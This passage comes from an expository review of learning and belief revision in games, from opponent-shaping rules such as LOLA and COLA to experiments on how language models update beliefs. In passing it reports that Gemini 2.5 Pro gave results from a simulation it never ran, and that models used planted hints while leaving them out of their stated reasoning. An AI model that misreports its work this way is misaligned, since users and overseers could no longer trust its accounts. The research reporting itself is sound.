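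B's overconfidence alone would not have this effect. If each player knew the other's view of c, their beliefs would converge to values near 0.8. A steady state near 0.8 still exists when they don't know each other's views, so someone who only looked for Berk–Nash equilibria could easily predict that outcome, but the players have no chance of reaching it. The result also holds if they only slightly overestimate how much they agree. It can even hold when one of them makes no mistakes and knows exactly how the other is mistaken.

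It requires a game in which a change in beliefs affects the expected output more through the players' actions than it does directly, and in the opposite direction. In this example, raising θ by 0.01 directly lowers the expected output by 0.004, but both players then shirk less, which raises it by 0.016. For two firms that choose how much to produce, the condition holds only if the cost of producing one more unit falls as output grows.

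Murooka and Yamamoto are more confident that beliefs will leave the neighbourhood of the truth than that they will stay at the extremes. A player who is certain of 0.7 expects an average output of c − 0.42 but sees c − 0.32. It would take about 400 rounds for this gap to reach twice the standard error, but she might eventually give up her model. She would need belief revision to do so, because she had given zero probability to the model's being wrong.

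### An opponent's next step

Learning programs that train together face a similar problem. A program's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Each step of *gradient descent* changes them slightly in the direction that most reduces a *loss*, which is a payoff with its sign reversed. A simple gradient learner treats the other program as fixed, even though both are learning.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule that takes the other program's next step into account. They published it in 2018, and it is known as LOLA. Suppose A controls a parameter x and has the loss L₁, while B controls y and has the loss L₂. Both losses depend on both parameters. The derivation takes four steps:

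1. A assumes that B will take a simple gradient step, Δy = −η ∂L₂/∂y. The number η is A's *look-ahead rate*, the size of step she expects.
2. A wants a low loss after B's step. For a small step, that loss is approximately L₁ + Δy × ∂L₁/∂y.
3. B's step depends on x, because x affects the slope of his loss. Increasing x changes Δy at the rate −η ∂²L₂/∂x∂y.
4. A differentiates the expression in step 2 with respect to x. Foerster and colleagues treat ∂L₁/∂y as a constant here, which drops one term. With δ as the size of A's own step, the update is

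Δx = −δ [∂L₁/∂x − η (∂²L₂/∂x∂y)(∂L₁/∂y)]

Without the part containing η, this is ordinary gradient descent. That part makes A change x so that B's next step helps her, which researchers call *opponent shaping*.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Simple gradient learners mostly learned to defect. Two LOLA agents cooperated because they learned *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Each LOLA agent wrongly assumed the other was a simple learner, but the mistake did no harm in this game.

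### The tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which it does. Two riders on a tandem face opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. They need to work together, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

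A simple learner stops adjusting when the slope of its own loss is zero. For both riders this slope is 2(x + y) − 2, so they stop at x + y = 1. Their total loss is 2(x + y)² − 2(x + y), which is 0 at that point. (They could reach −0.5 if they agreed on x + y = 0.5.)

For a LOLA agent, ∂L₁/∂y is 2(x + y) and ∂²L₂/∂x∂y is 2. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, A's update is therefore

Δx = −δ [2(x + y) − 2 − 0.4(x + y)] = −δ [1.6(x + y) − 2]

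B's update is the same. Both stop at x + y = 2/1.6 = 1.25, where the total loss is 2 × 1.5625 − 2.5 = 0.625. At x + y = 1, A pedals harder because she expects B to ease off in response. B reasons the same way, and both end up worse off than two simple learners. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". They keep the term that the original rule dropped, which moves the stopping point to 1.33. They also prove that with any look-ahead rate, LOLA agents can only settle where both do worse than simple learners.

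If B really is a simple learner and takes steps of the same size as A's, A gains by assuming that he is one. The sum x + y settles at about 1.11, but she keeps pedalling harder forwards while he pedals harder backwards, so her loss falls without limit and his rises.

### Learners that are right about each other

A could instead assume that B is a LOLA agent, but she would be wrong again if he made the same assumption about her. Willi, Letcher and colleagues show in *COLA* (2022) that adding more levels doesn't always help. If the look-ahead rate and step size are both 1 and the riders are at x + y = 1, a simple learner doesn't move and a LOLA agent moves by 4. An agent that expects a LOLA agent moves by 12, and one that expects that agent moves by 28. The steps keep growing with each level.

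COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, replaces the levels with two update functions, f for A and g for B, that predict each other correctly:

f(x, y) = −α × the slope in x of L₁(x, y + g(x, y))

g(x, y) = −α × the slope in y of L₂(x + f(x, y), y)

Here α is both the look-ahead rate and the step size. The method represents f and g by neural networks and trains them to make the two sides of each equation as close as possible.

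In the tandem game, we can find a solution by hand. At α = 0.1, one solution has both riders move by about 0.171 − 0.146(x + y), so they stop at 1.17. For a fair comparison, the LOLA agents should also use the exact loss after B's step, not the approximation in step 2:

| Both riders are | x + y settles at | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient learners | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA agents, original update | 1.25 | 0.625 |
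| LOLA agents, exact loss | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| Agents with consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.40 |

When the agents predict each other correctly, the loss falls by about half. Willi and colleagues prove that agents with consistent updates can still fail, although researchers had suspected that LOLA failed in this game because each agent was wrong about the other.

Letcher and colleagues had pointed to a different mistake. A LOLA agent chooses x as if the opponent could already respond to the new x, but the opponent can't see it until the next step. An older rule called LookAhead predicts the opponent's step without trying to influence it. In the tandem game, LookAhead keeps the riders at x + y = 1, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma its agents mostly defect. Trying to influence the opponent is therefore harmful in the tandem game but useful in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues' method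 makes agents try less to influence each other when doing so would push them away from a stable point. In their experiments, it matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and did better in the tandem game.

Consistency doesn't determine how an agent learns either, because the equations can have several solutions. At α = 0.1, the tandem game has another solution in which the riders overshoot by more each time and never settle. COLA also assumes that each agent knows the other's loss and current parameters, which real opponents may not reveal.

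### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that must learn from experience what others will do. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own choices as separate, while an *embedded* agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include itself. The embedded agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its environment, and learns from both.

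An agent's own action can be evidence about what other agents will do. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks the other player is equally likely to be a copy, which will make the same choice, or an unrelated agent, which cooperates half the time. Under either hypothesis, the agent considers its own two actions equally likely. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.75 if the agent cooperates and 0.25 if it defects. The expected value of cooperating is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, and that of defecting is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, so the agent cooperates. It would defect if it thought the probability of facing a copy was below 3/7.

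This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* recommends defecting, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defenders of cooperation reply that exact copies can't choose differently, so either both get 3 or both get 1. Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential reasoning for agents that resemble one another, for example because they come from the same base model or have independently found similar solutions to a task. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

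Nash equilibrium doesn't allow an agent's own choice to be evidence about the others' choices, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new concepts. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent best-responds to its own beliefs, including beliefs about itself and about how its choices relate to others' choices. An *embedded equilibrium* is the counterpart of Nash equilibrium and uses the actual similarities between the agents. If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, play converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium.

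Nachbar's results show how hard it is for every agent to have a grain of truth at once. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with idealised agents that consider all computable universes. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle lets each agent's hypotheses include other agents of the same kind. The agents give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents expect some similarity from the start. No real computer could carry out this reasoning exactly, and a practical system might expect much more or much less similarity.

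Self-prediction also brings back the problem of conditioning on events with probability zero. An agent that is certain it will defect can't use conditional probability to work out what cooperating would indicate about its copy. It needs another rule to compare the two actions, unless it keeps some doubt about its choice.

### Inferring how a co-player learns

An agent could also try to work out a co-player's learning rule from their interaction. In the stag hunt, it can tell a light-weight player from a heavy-weight one after a single mutual mistake, because their next moves differ. It can't tell them apart if they cooperate without a mistake, however long they play.

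A simpler task is to infer a co-player's fixed traits. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), each agent estimates four traits of its partner: how inclined it is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it follows its preferences, and how much weight it gives to the agent's interests. The agent updates its estimates after every interaction using a *particle filter*, which keeps many candidate sets of values and gives more weight to those that predict the partner's behaviour well. The estimates became more precise over time but had little effect on cooperation. In one comparison, the partner's weight on the agent's interests was fixed at 0.7. When the agent gave the partner's interests a weight of 0.5 or more, cooperation was close to its maximum with or without this learning. None of the four traits describes how the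 partner changes its beliefs, so an agent could estimate all four correctly and still mispredict a partner that is learning.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, train sequence models, which choose each action based on everything that has happened so far in an episode, against a varied population of co-players. The trained models find good replies to a co-player during the episode. This works as a fast learning rule, although the researchers didn't build one into the models, specify what the models should infer, or tell them how their co-players learn. Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent trained for its own reward, can produce cooperation if the co-players are varied enough.

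Such a model doesn't need LOLA's assumption that the opponent is a simple learner, but what it can infer still depends on which co-players it trained with. Training only with light-weight stag hunters gives a model no basis for inferring that a partner might keep choosing stag after a mistake.

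## How language models revise their beliefs during play

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. When it plays a game, it takes the rules and the moves so far as input and outputs an action. In most experiments it keeps no separate record of its beliefs and processes the whole history again each round, with the latest move added. Nobody writes down its rule for revising beliefs, so researchers have to infer the rule by comparing the beliefs it forms from shorter and longer histories.

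In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models often revised their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The size of the error depended on the model, the order of the evidence, the length of the interaction, whether the model reasoned in writing before it answered, and how the researchers measured its beliefs.

### Three ways to read a belief

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability. A second way is to decode the belief from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers train a small program called a *probe* to predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from these numbers. If the probe also succeeds on new games, the activations contain information about that fact, though the model may not use it. A third way is to infer the belief from the model's choices. A model that risks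 1 to win 2 on an event acts as if the event is at least 33% likely, if it is playing to win.

These methods can disagree. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the first and third on medical diagnoses. They asked for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. Then they tried to predict the patient's true condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from both. If adding the decision improves the prediction, the decision contains information that the stated probability left out. The test requires no assumption about the model's preferences. A model that answered and acted at random would pass, because its decisions would add no information, so a second test checks that the choices shift systematically as the stated probability rises. The models' decisions did contain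 extra information, but the strongest models' stated probabilities left out little.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's different answers about the same case. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden werewolf among them. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a bet or a vote. Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's degree of belief in each case from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put the answers to different cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Some of these models seemed to have a consistent belief but to express it on different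 scales when stating probabilities and when betting, so their bets did not match their stated probabilities.

A mismatch between belief and action isn't always a mistake. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) gives the example of a werewolf that votes against its own teammate to avoid suspicion. Anyone who inferred its beliefs from this vote, without considering its goals, would conclude the opposite of what it believes.

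A model's beliefs can also depend on which conversation they come from. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events. An agent that assigns probability 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite would pay 1.1 for two bets that together return exactly 1, so it loses money whatever happens. When each question came in a separate conversation, almost every model made errors of this kind in more than half the cases. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B made one such error in 30 cases. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's belief can also change considerably within a conversation as the model reasons, without any new evidence. For a game theorist, the player is therefore closer to a single conversation at a particular moment than to the model as a whole.

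### Updating at half strength

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type plays A with probability 0.8 in every round, and the second with probability 0.4. The first type is twice as likely to play A, so each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type. After two A's the odds are 4 to 1, so the correct belief in the first type is 0.8, and a player who holds any other belief has updated by the wrong amount.

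Each observation adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, here log 2. An agent that updates at half strength adds only half that, so it multiplies the odds by √2, or about 1.41. After two A's its odds are 2 to 1.

| Belief in the first type | Before play | After one A | After two A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Half-strength updating | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

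If the agent accepts the stated probabilities, its beliefs violate the chain rule at both steps. Before play, it gives probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to "first type, plays A" and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to "second type, plays A". After it sees an A, its belief in the first type should be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67, but it is 0.59. Starting from 0.59, a second A should raise the belief to 0.74, but it rises only to 0.67. The agent never saw an event it had given probability zero, so its beliefs violate even forward consistency, the loosest standard in the theorem on introspection.

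The gap can change what the agent does. If a reply is worth making only when the first type is at least 70% likely, an agent that updates exactly makes it after seeing two A's, while one that updates at half strength waits for a third.

Slow updating can still obey the chain rule. The heavy-weight stag hunter changed his forecast slowly because he had a strong prior, and he obeyed the rule throughout. The half-strength agent would obey it too if it thought that the two types play A with probabilities of about 0.714 and 0.505. An A would then multiply the odds by 1.41 and a B would divide them by 1.73, the same changes that half-strength updating makes. An observer who sees only the agent's beliefs about the type therefore can't tell whether the agent updates incorrectly or updates correctly but is wrong about how the types play.

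Discounting evidence can also be justified. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting method that multiplies each update in log-odds by a number below 1. It does this because pieces of evidence often overlap, as when two news reports come from one source, and adding the full updates would count the same information twice. In the game above, the moves are independent once the type is known, so this reason doesn't apply.

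### Three games and a measure of coherence

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, followed information from what a model observes, through its beliefs, to its actions. Their main experiments used three models whose activations anyone can inspect: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- *Repeated matrix games.* The model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. In the basic version, the model sees the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probabilities with which the opponent chooses.
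- *A larger version of Kuhn poker.* Three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds without seeing the others' cards.
- *The Chameleon.* Three of four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it escapes detection or guesses the word.

Sobotka and colleagues asked the models about the hidden facts and also trained probes on the models' activations from just before they chose an action. The beliefs decoded by the probes were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which an ordinary probe was impractical and the researchers used a cruder method.

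A probe might compute the answer itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the model. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor directly on the payoffs and past moves. It was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which requires little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's Nash equilibrium. The probe succeeded at both, so the model must have computed some of the information the probe used.

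Both kinds of belief became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the model only had to match the opponent's moves to one of two stated strategies. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds.

To judge how the models updated, Sobotka and colleagues used the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, which comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). That earlier work measured models that had learned only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more coherently. For two possible types z and z′, the calculation has three steps:

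1. Measure how much the model's log-odds between z and z′ change after the opponent's latest move a.
2. Calculate the change that Bayes' rule requires, which is log (probability of a from type z / probability of a from type z′).
3. Collect these pairs of numbers from many games and compute their correlation.

In the poker and Chameleon games, nobody specifies how likely each move is, so the researchers used the probabilities that the opposing model gave the move under each hypothesis. For example, they used the probabilities it gave when told in turn that it held each possible card.

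A model whose updates are always half the correct size would still get a perfect coefficient of 1, because its updates are exactly proportional to the correct ones. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also fitted a line to the pairs. A slope of 1 means that the updates are the correct size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that they are half that size.

In the matrix games, the slope for Llama's decoded beliefs started at about 1 and fell below 1 as play continued, so the beliefs still shifted in the right direction but responded less and less to each new move. The other games and models showed similar declines. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two games. Stated beliefs were less coherent from the start and also deteriorated.

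An imperfect probe could explain part of this. Random errors in reading the beliefs would lower the correlation but not, on average, the slope. The decline also appeared in matrix games with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the researchers used the models' stated beliefs instead of a probe. It was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered.

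Shrinking updates can be worse than uniformly small ones. If the opponent always plays A, the half-strength agent eventually becomes almost certain that it faces the first type. But if an agent gives the first move full weight, the second half of that, the third a quarter, and so on, all the A's it ever sees count for no more than two full-weight moves, so its belief never rises above 0.8. The measured slopes may fall more slowly than this, but any decline gives early moves too much influence. A mistaken but fixed idea of how the two types play can't explain the decline either. The model would have to believe that later moves are weaker evidence of the type than earlier ones, although the prompt gives each type the same probabilities in every round.

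### From beliefs to actions

Even an accurate belief does not predict play if the model fails to act on it. Sobotka and colleagues found that in about 95% of the matrix games, the model would have earned more by making a best reply to its own decoded belief. For Llama, best replies to the decoded belief would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible from knowing the opponent's true strategy. Llama's actual play got only 34% of the way from random choice to the best possible play. Its stated beliefs were also better than its choices.

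The researchers then shifted the activations in the direction that a probe associated with a different belief. In about 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%, this moved the models' choices towards what they would do if that belief were true. With gpt-oss in the poker game, the effect was no better than chance. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. Llama readily chose the best action when it was labelled A but was much less reliable when it was labelled B, and reordering the actions in the prompt did not remove the preference. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices a good deal and reduced this bias, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs.

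Models can also act well when no one can detect a belief behind their choices. In one version of the matrix games, the two types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play. The probes were worst at identifying the type in this version, yet Llama chose the best action against the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded to the past moves and the payoffs directly, without first deciding which type it faced.

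Whether the decoded information counts as a belief is debatable. Sobotka and colleagues define a model's belief as the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it. But if beliefs are whatever best explains an agent's choices, the view Smolin and Wilder set out to test, then a model that ignores the information never believed it. The payoff comparison doesn't depend on which definition we use, since the information was available and would have helped. But to predict what the model will do next, we need the belief that its choices reflect, which may differ from the most accurate estimate.

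The gap between belief and action seems to be smaller in newer models. A best reply to GPT-5.4 mini's own stated belief would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Sobotka and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures may overstate the gap in those models.

### Order, repetition and written reasoning

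Bayes' rule leads to the same belief whatever order independent pieces of evidence arrive in, but people often depart from it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses terms from psychology for these departures. *Primacy* is giving too much weight to early information, *recency* is giving too much to late information, and *conservatism* is updating too little.

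Language models also show order effects. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models estimated an unknown function from a few data points, and their final estimates could change when the same points came in a different order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, gave the same estimate regardless of order. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models balanced evidence for and against something they already believed. The models stayed closer to that belief when the supporting evidence came first. Paraphrases of one document also shifted their beliefs almost as much as independent documents did, so the models were partly counting the same evidence more than once.

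It is not clear why evidence has an extra effect on a model's beliefs when it comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moved a single piece of evidence to different positions in an otherwise identical text and measured how far the belief shifted. The extra effect of the first position was the same before and after the later training stage it examined, so that stage did not create the effect. Sobotka and colleagues found that the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's activations, and the middle ones the hardest. An opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and the end and cheating in between, although Sobotka and colleagues did not test that strategy.

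In a game, giving somewhat more weight to recent moves can be reasonable. An opponent who is learning may no longer play as it did ten rounds ago, so its latest moves are a better guide to its next one. This reason doesn't apply when the opponent's strategy is fixed and the model has that information.

Instructions only partly change how language models revise their beliefs. In the persuasion games in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict a defendant. The probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and the order of the evidence still had an effect when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. But when the prompt gave a precise formula for biased updating, large models shifted in the direction the formula predicts and by roughly the predicted amount.

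Other experiments found the opposite of conservatism. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which experiments to run next and reacted more strongly to new results than a rational agent would. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model that already held a strong belief was given 25 facts supporting it and 25 opposing it. Its belief fell to 0.51, whereas explicitly combining the prior belief with the evidence gave 0.74. The model seemed to set aside its earlier belief and rely on the text in its prompt. These tasks differ from Sobotka and colleagues' games, where the models saw one small piece of evidence per round and the prompt specified the hypotheses. Still, models don't seem to have a general tendency to update too little, so an observer can't correct for one.

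Written reasoning makes the largest difference to how accurately models revise their beliefs. Filbry and colleagues tested models on twenty questions and on using measurements to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. The prompt for the protein task supplied the prior and the probability of every result. Without reasoning, all five models' beliefs drifted far from the correct ones after a few observations. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer on the simpler protein problems. On harder problems, where the probabilities have no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that it needed a simulation and then reported results from one it had never run. When it could run code, its errors almost disappeared.

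Reasoning helped much less in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, where the models' beliefs were nearly the same before and after reasoning. One likely explanation is that Filbry and colleagues' models had every number they needed and only had to do the arithmetic. In most games, players aren't told how likely each opponent is to make each move, and better arithmetic doesn't help much if they have to guess those probabilities.

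Long experience doesn't necessarily help either. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of people improved over repeated rounds of a coordination game, while groups of language models mostly stayed at the same level over ten games and sometimes got worse.

### After a surprise

It is hard to say which events would require a language model to revise its beliefs rather than update them. The model gives every possible next word some positive probability, so no text is strictly impossible for it. A low probability also doesn't reliably show that the model treats an event as impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that under some conditions models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake, which is impossible, than to it getting one from an explorer, which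 is only unlikely.

Language models use zero when they put numbers on their beliefs. In one study in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, which means that it assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty in the other hypothesis, but about a quarter of GPT-4o's final probabilities were below 95%. Its zeros therefore can't all have meant "impossible" in the sense that the theory requires.

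The closest evidence concerns events that are merely surprising. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), people and models judged runners from their race results. When a fast runner lost once to a slower one, some models abandoned or even reversed their view of who was faster, despite all the other results. People reacted more moderately. The analysis was tentative and relied on reading individual cases.

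Language models had mixed success at noticing hidden rule changes. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents were better at noticing that a new factor had begun to matter than that a familiar factor now had the opposite effect. They caught only the first kind of change in 17.7% of episodes and only the second in 4.1%. But on a classic card-sorting test, where the rule changes without warning, all but one of the models in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) did better than people. In the card test, players get feedback on whether each choice was right, so they soon learn that the old rule has failed. In *AdaExploreBench*, the agents had to look for such evidence themselves, and often they did not explore enough to find it.

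None of these experiments shows whether a model treats an opponent's unexpected move as deliberate or as a mistake. In the concert game, that interpretation determines whether a player expects Chopin or Mozart.

A developer can avoid part of this uncertainty by writing a revision rule into the software around the model. The memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) stores a probability for each of a fact's known values. When it observes an unlisted value, it adds that value with a small probability ε and then applies Bayes' rule, assuming that any observation is wrong with the same probability ε. If two values are listed and the system observes a third, the two ε's nearly cancel, and the new value ends up with a probability of about 2/3 however small ε is. As with Selten's trembles, the belief after a surprise depends on the ratio of two small probabilities, and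 here the developer has set that ratio to 1.

### Can a model predict its own revisions?

Most experiments on introspection in language models test something easier than full introspection, which is whether a model can predict its own behaviour.

Some results suggest that a language model can draw on information about itself that its behaviour doesn't reveal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model that had learned from records of the first one's behaviour. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reviews other tests, in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and large models could notice the change.

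Other results suggest that models lack special access to their own workings. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also discusses evidence that a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it. Since a model resembles itself most, it could predict its own behavior well without special access.

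The same review includes a result more relevant to belief revision. Laine and colleagues gave models situations that fit two decision rules equally well and asked which rule they would use. The models predicted their own choice only slightly better than chance. A surprised player often faces a similar choice between new beliefs.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with what they do. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24. Other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour better, at 0.35, and questions about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28. The models' self-descriptions were therefore partly right, but mostly because they are true of such models in general. Models' explanations of their past choices are no more dependable. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used them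 to reach an answer but usually left them out of their written reasoning. People also give confident but false reasons for what they did.

*DERELAB* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models understand their own updating. It has models judge whether a conclusion still follows after new information arrives, and whether that information strengthens or weakens the conclusion. For one version of Gemma 4, measured confirmation bias was almost zero (−0.007) when the strengthen-or-weaken question came second, and 0.259 when it came first. The model's answers about how evidence affects a conclusion therefore depended on whether it had already judged if the conclusion still followed.

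These experiments do not ask a model to predict its own future beliefs. A researcher could test this by asking the model what it would believe about its opponent after a certain move, then adding that move to a copy of the conversation and asking for its belief again. Training might improve such predictions, but it could also change the beliefs themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed the behaviour.

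## Predicting play between language-model agents with unknown revision rules

An analyst who wants to predict a game between two language models usually doesn't know how either will revise its beliefs. She could try to prove that play settles into a predictable pattern regardless of the details of how they update, or try to infer each model's revision rule from what it writes and does. Neither approach has fully succeeded, so it also matters which predictions she can make without knowing the rules.

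### Sampling a hypothesis and replying to it

Kalai and Lehrer's players update by Bayes' rule and always make a best reply. Language models choose their words partly at random, so Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, weakens the second requirement. A *reasonably reasoning* agent meets two conditions:

- *Bayesian updating.* It starts with probabilities for the other players' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule.
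- *Eventual best response.* For every margin ε, however small, there is a round after which its plan for the rest of the game is always within ε of the best it could do, given its own beliefs. This must hold with probability 1, but only along the course that play actually takes.

Kang suggests that language models can meet the second condition by *posterior-sampling best response*. The agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent at random, according to its current probabilities, and plays a best reply to that hypothesis as if it were certain. If it assigns 90% probability to tit-for-tat and 10% to always defecting, it replies to tit-for-tat nine times out of ten.

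This costs little once the agent is nearly certain. As far as the agent knows, the real opponent is another random draw from the same probabilities, so its reply can be wrong only if the two draws differ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18

and it shrinks to zero as one hypothesis takes all the probability. The agent doesn't have to distinguish hypotheses that make no difference to its payoffs from then on.

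The theorem states that if all players are reasonably reasoning and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. More exactly, with probability 1 there is, for every ε, a round after which the probabilities of future play are always within ε of those in some ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. (The measure of distance gives later rounds less weight.) The proof has three steps:

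1. *Forecasts become accurate.* With a grain of truth, each player's forecast of future play approaches the true probabilities. This follows from a result that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962.
2. *Replies become nearly optimal.* For agents that sample, the loss disappears as their probabilities concentrate on hypotheses with the right consequences for their payoffs.
3. *An equilibrium lies nearby.* Each player now makes a nearly best reply to a nearly correct forecast. Following a method of Norman's, Kang shows that some ε-Nash equilibrium has almost the same course of play. The players may still be wrong about points that play doesn't reach.

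The theorem doesn't cover games like matching pennies, where each player would do worse by openly committing to one action than by randomizing. Kang also assumes that sampling agents carry out the plans they choose, and that each agent's finite list of hypotheses includes the opponent's actual strategy.

This last assumption is strong when the opponent is learning too. Kang points out that an opponent with a fixed way of updating and choosing has a single strategy, because the history of play determines the probability of each of its actions. But the list must then contain that strategy, which includes the effects of the opponent's revision rule. So the analyst can ignore the agents' revision rules only if the agents have already allowed for one another's, which Nachbar showed is hard for both to do at once.

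### How much the updating can go wrong

The conclusion does not require exact Bayesian updating. After twenty observations in favour of the true hypothesis, the half-strength agent of the previous section has odds of about a thousand to one, compared with about a million to one for an exact Bayesian. The half-strength agent violates Kang's first condition but still becomes certain of the truth, more slowly.

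Shrinking updates, which Sobotka and colleagues found in several models, are more harmful. In the earlier example, where each observation counted half as much as the one before, the belief never rose above 0.8. An agent that samples from this belief replies to the wrong type one time in five, however long it plays, and the bound on its expected loss stays at 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. If the weights fall more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., their sum grows without limit and the agent can still learn the truth. These two cases are hard to tell apart from measurements over a few rounds.

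Models also often fail to act on their own beliefs, which counts against the second condition. In Kang's experiments, software outside the model handles part of the step from belief to action. The model names a strategy the opponent might be using, and the software simulates several replies to it and picks the one that earns the most.

### Five games in self-play

The experiments used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the other three, two shops decided when to run promotions, a helper faced a recipient who could shirk, and a seller chose the quality of a product that a buyer could refuse. Two copies of the model played each game 20 times. A game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued after each round with probability 0.75.

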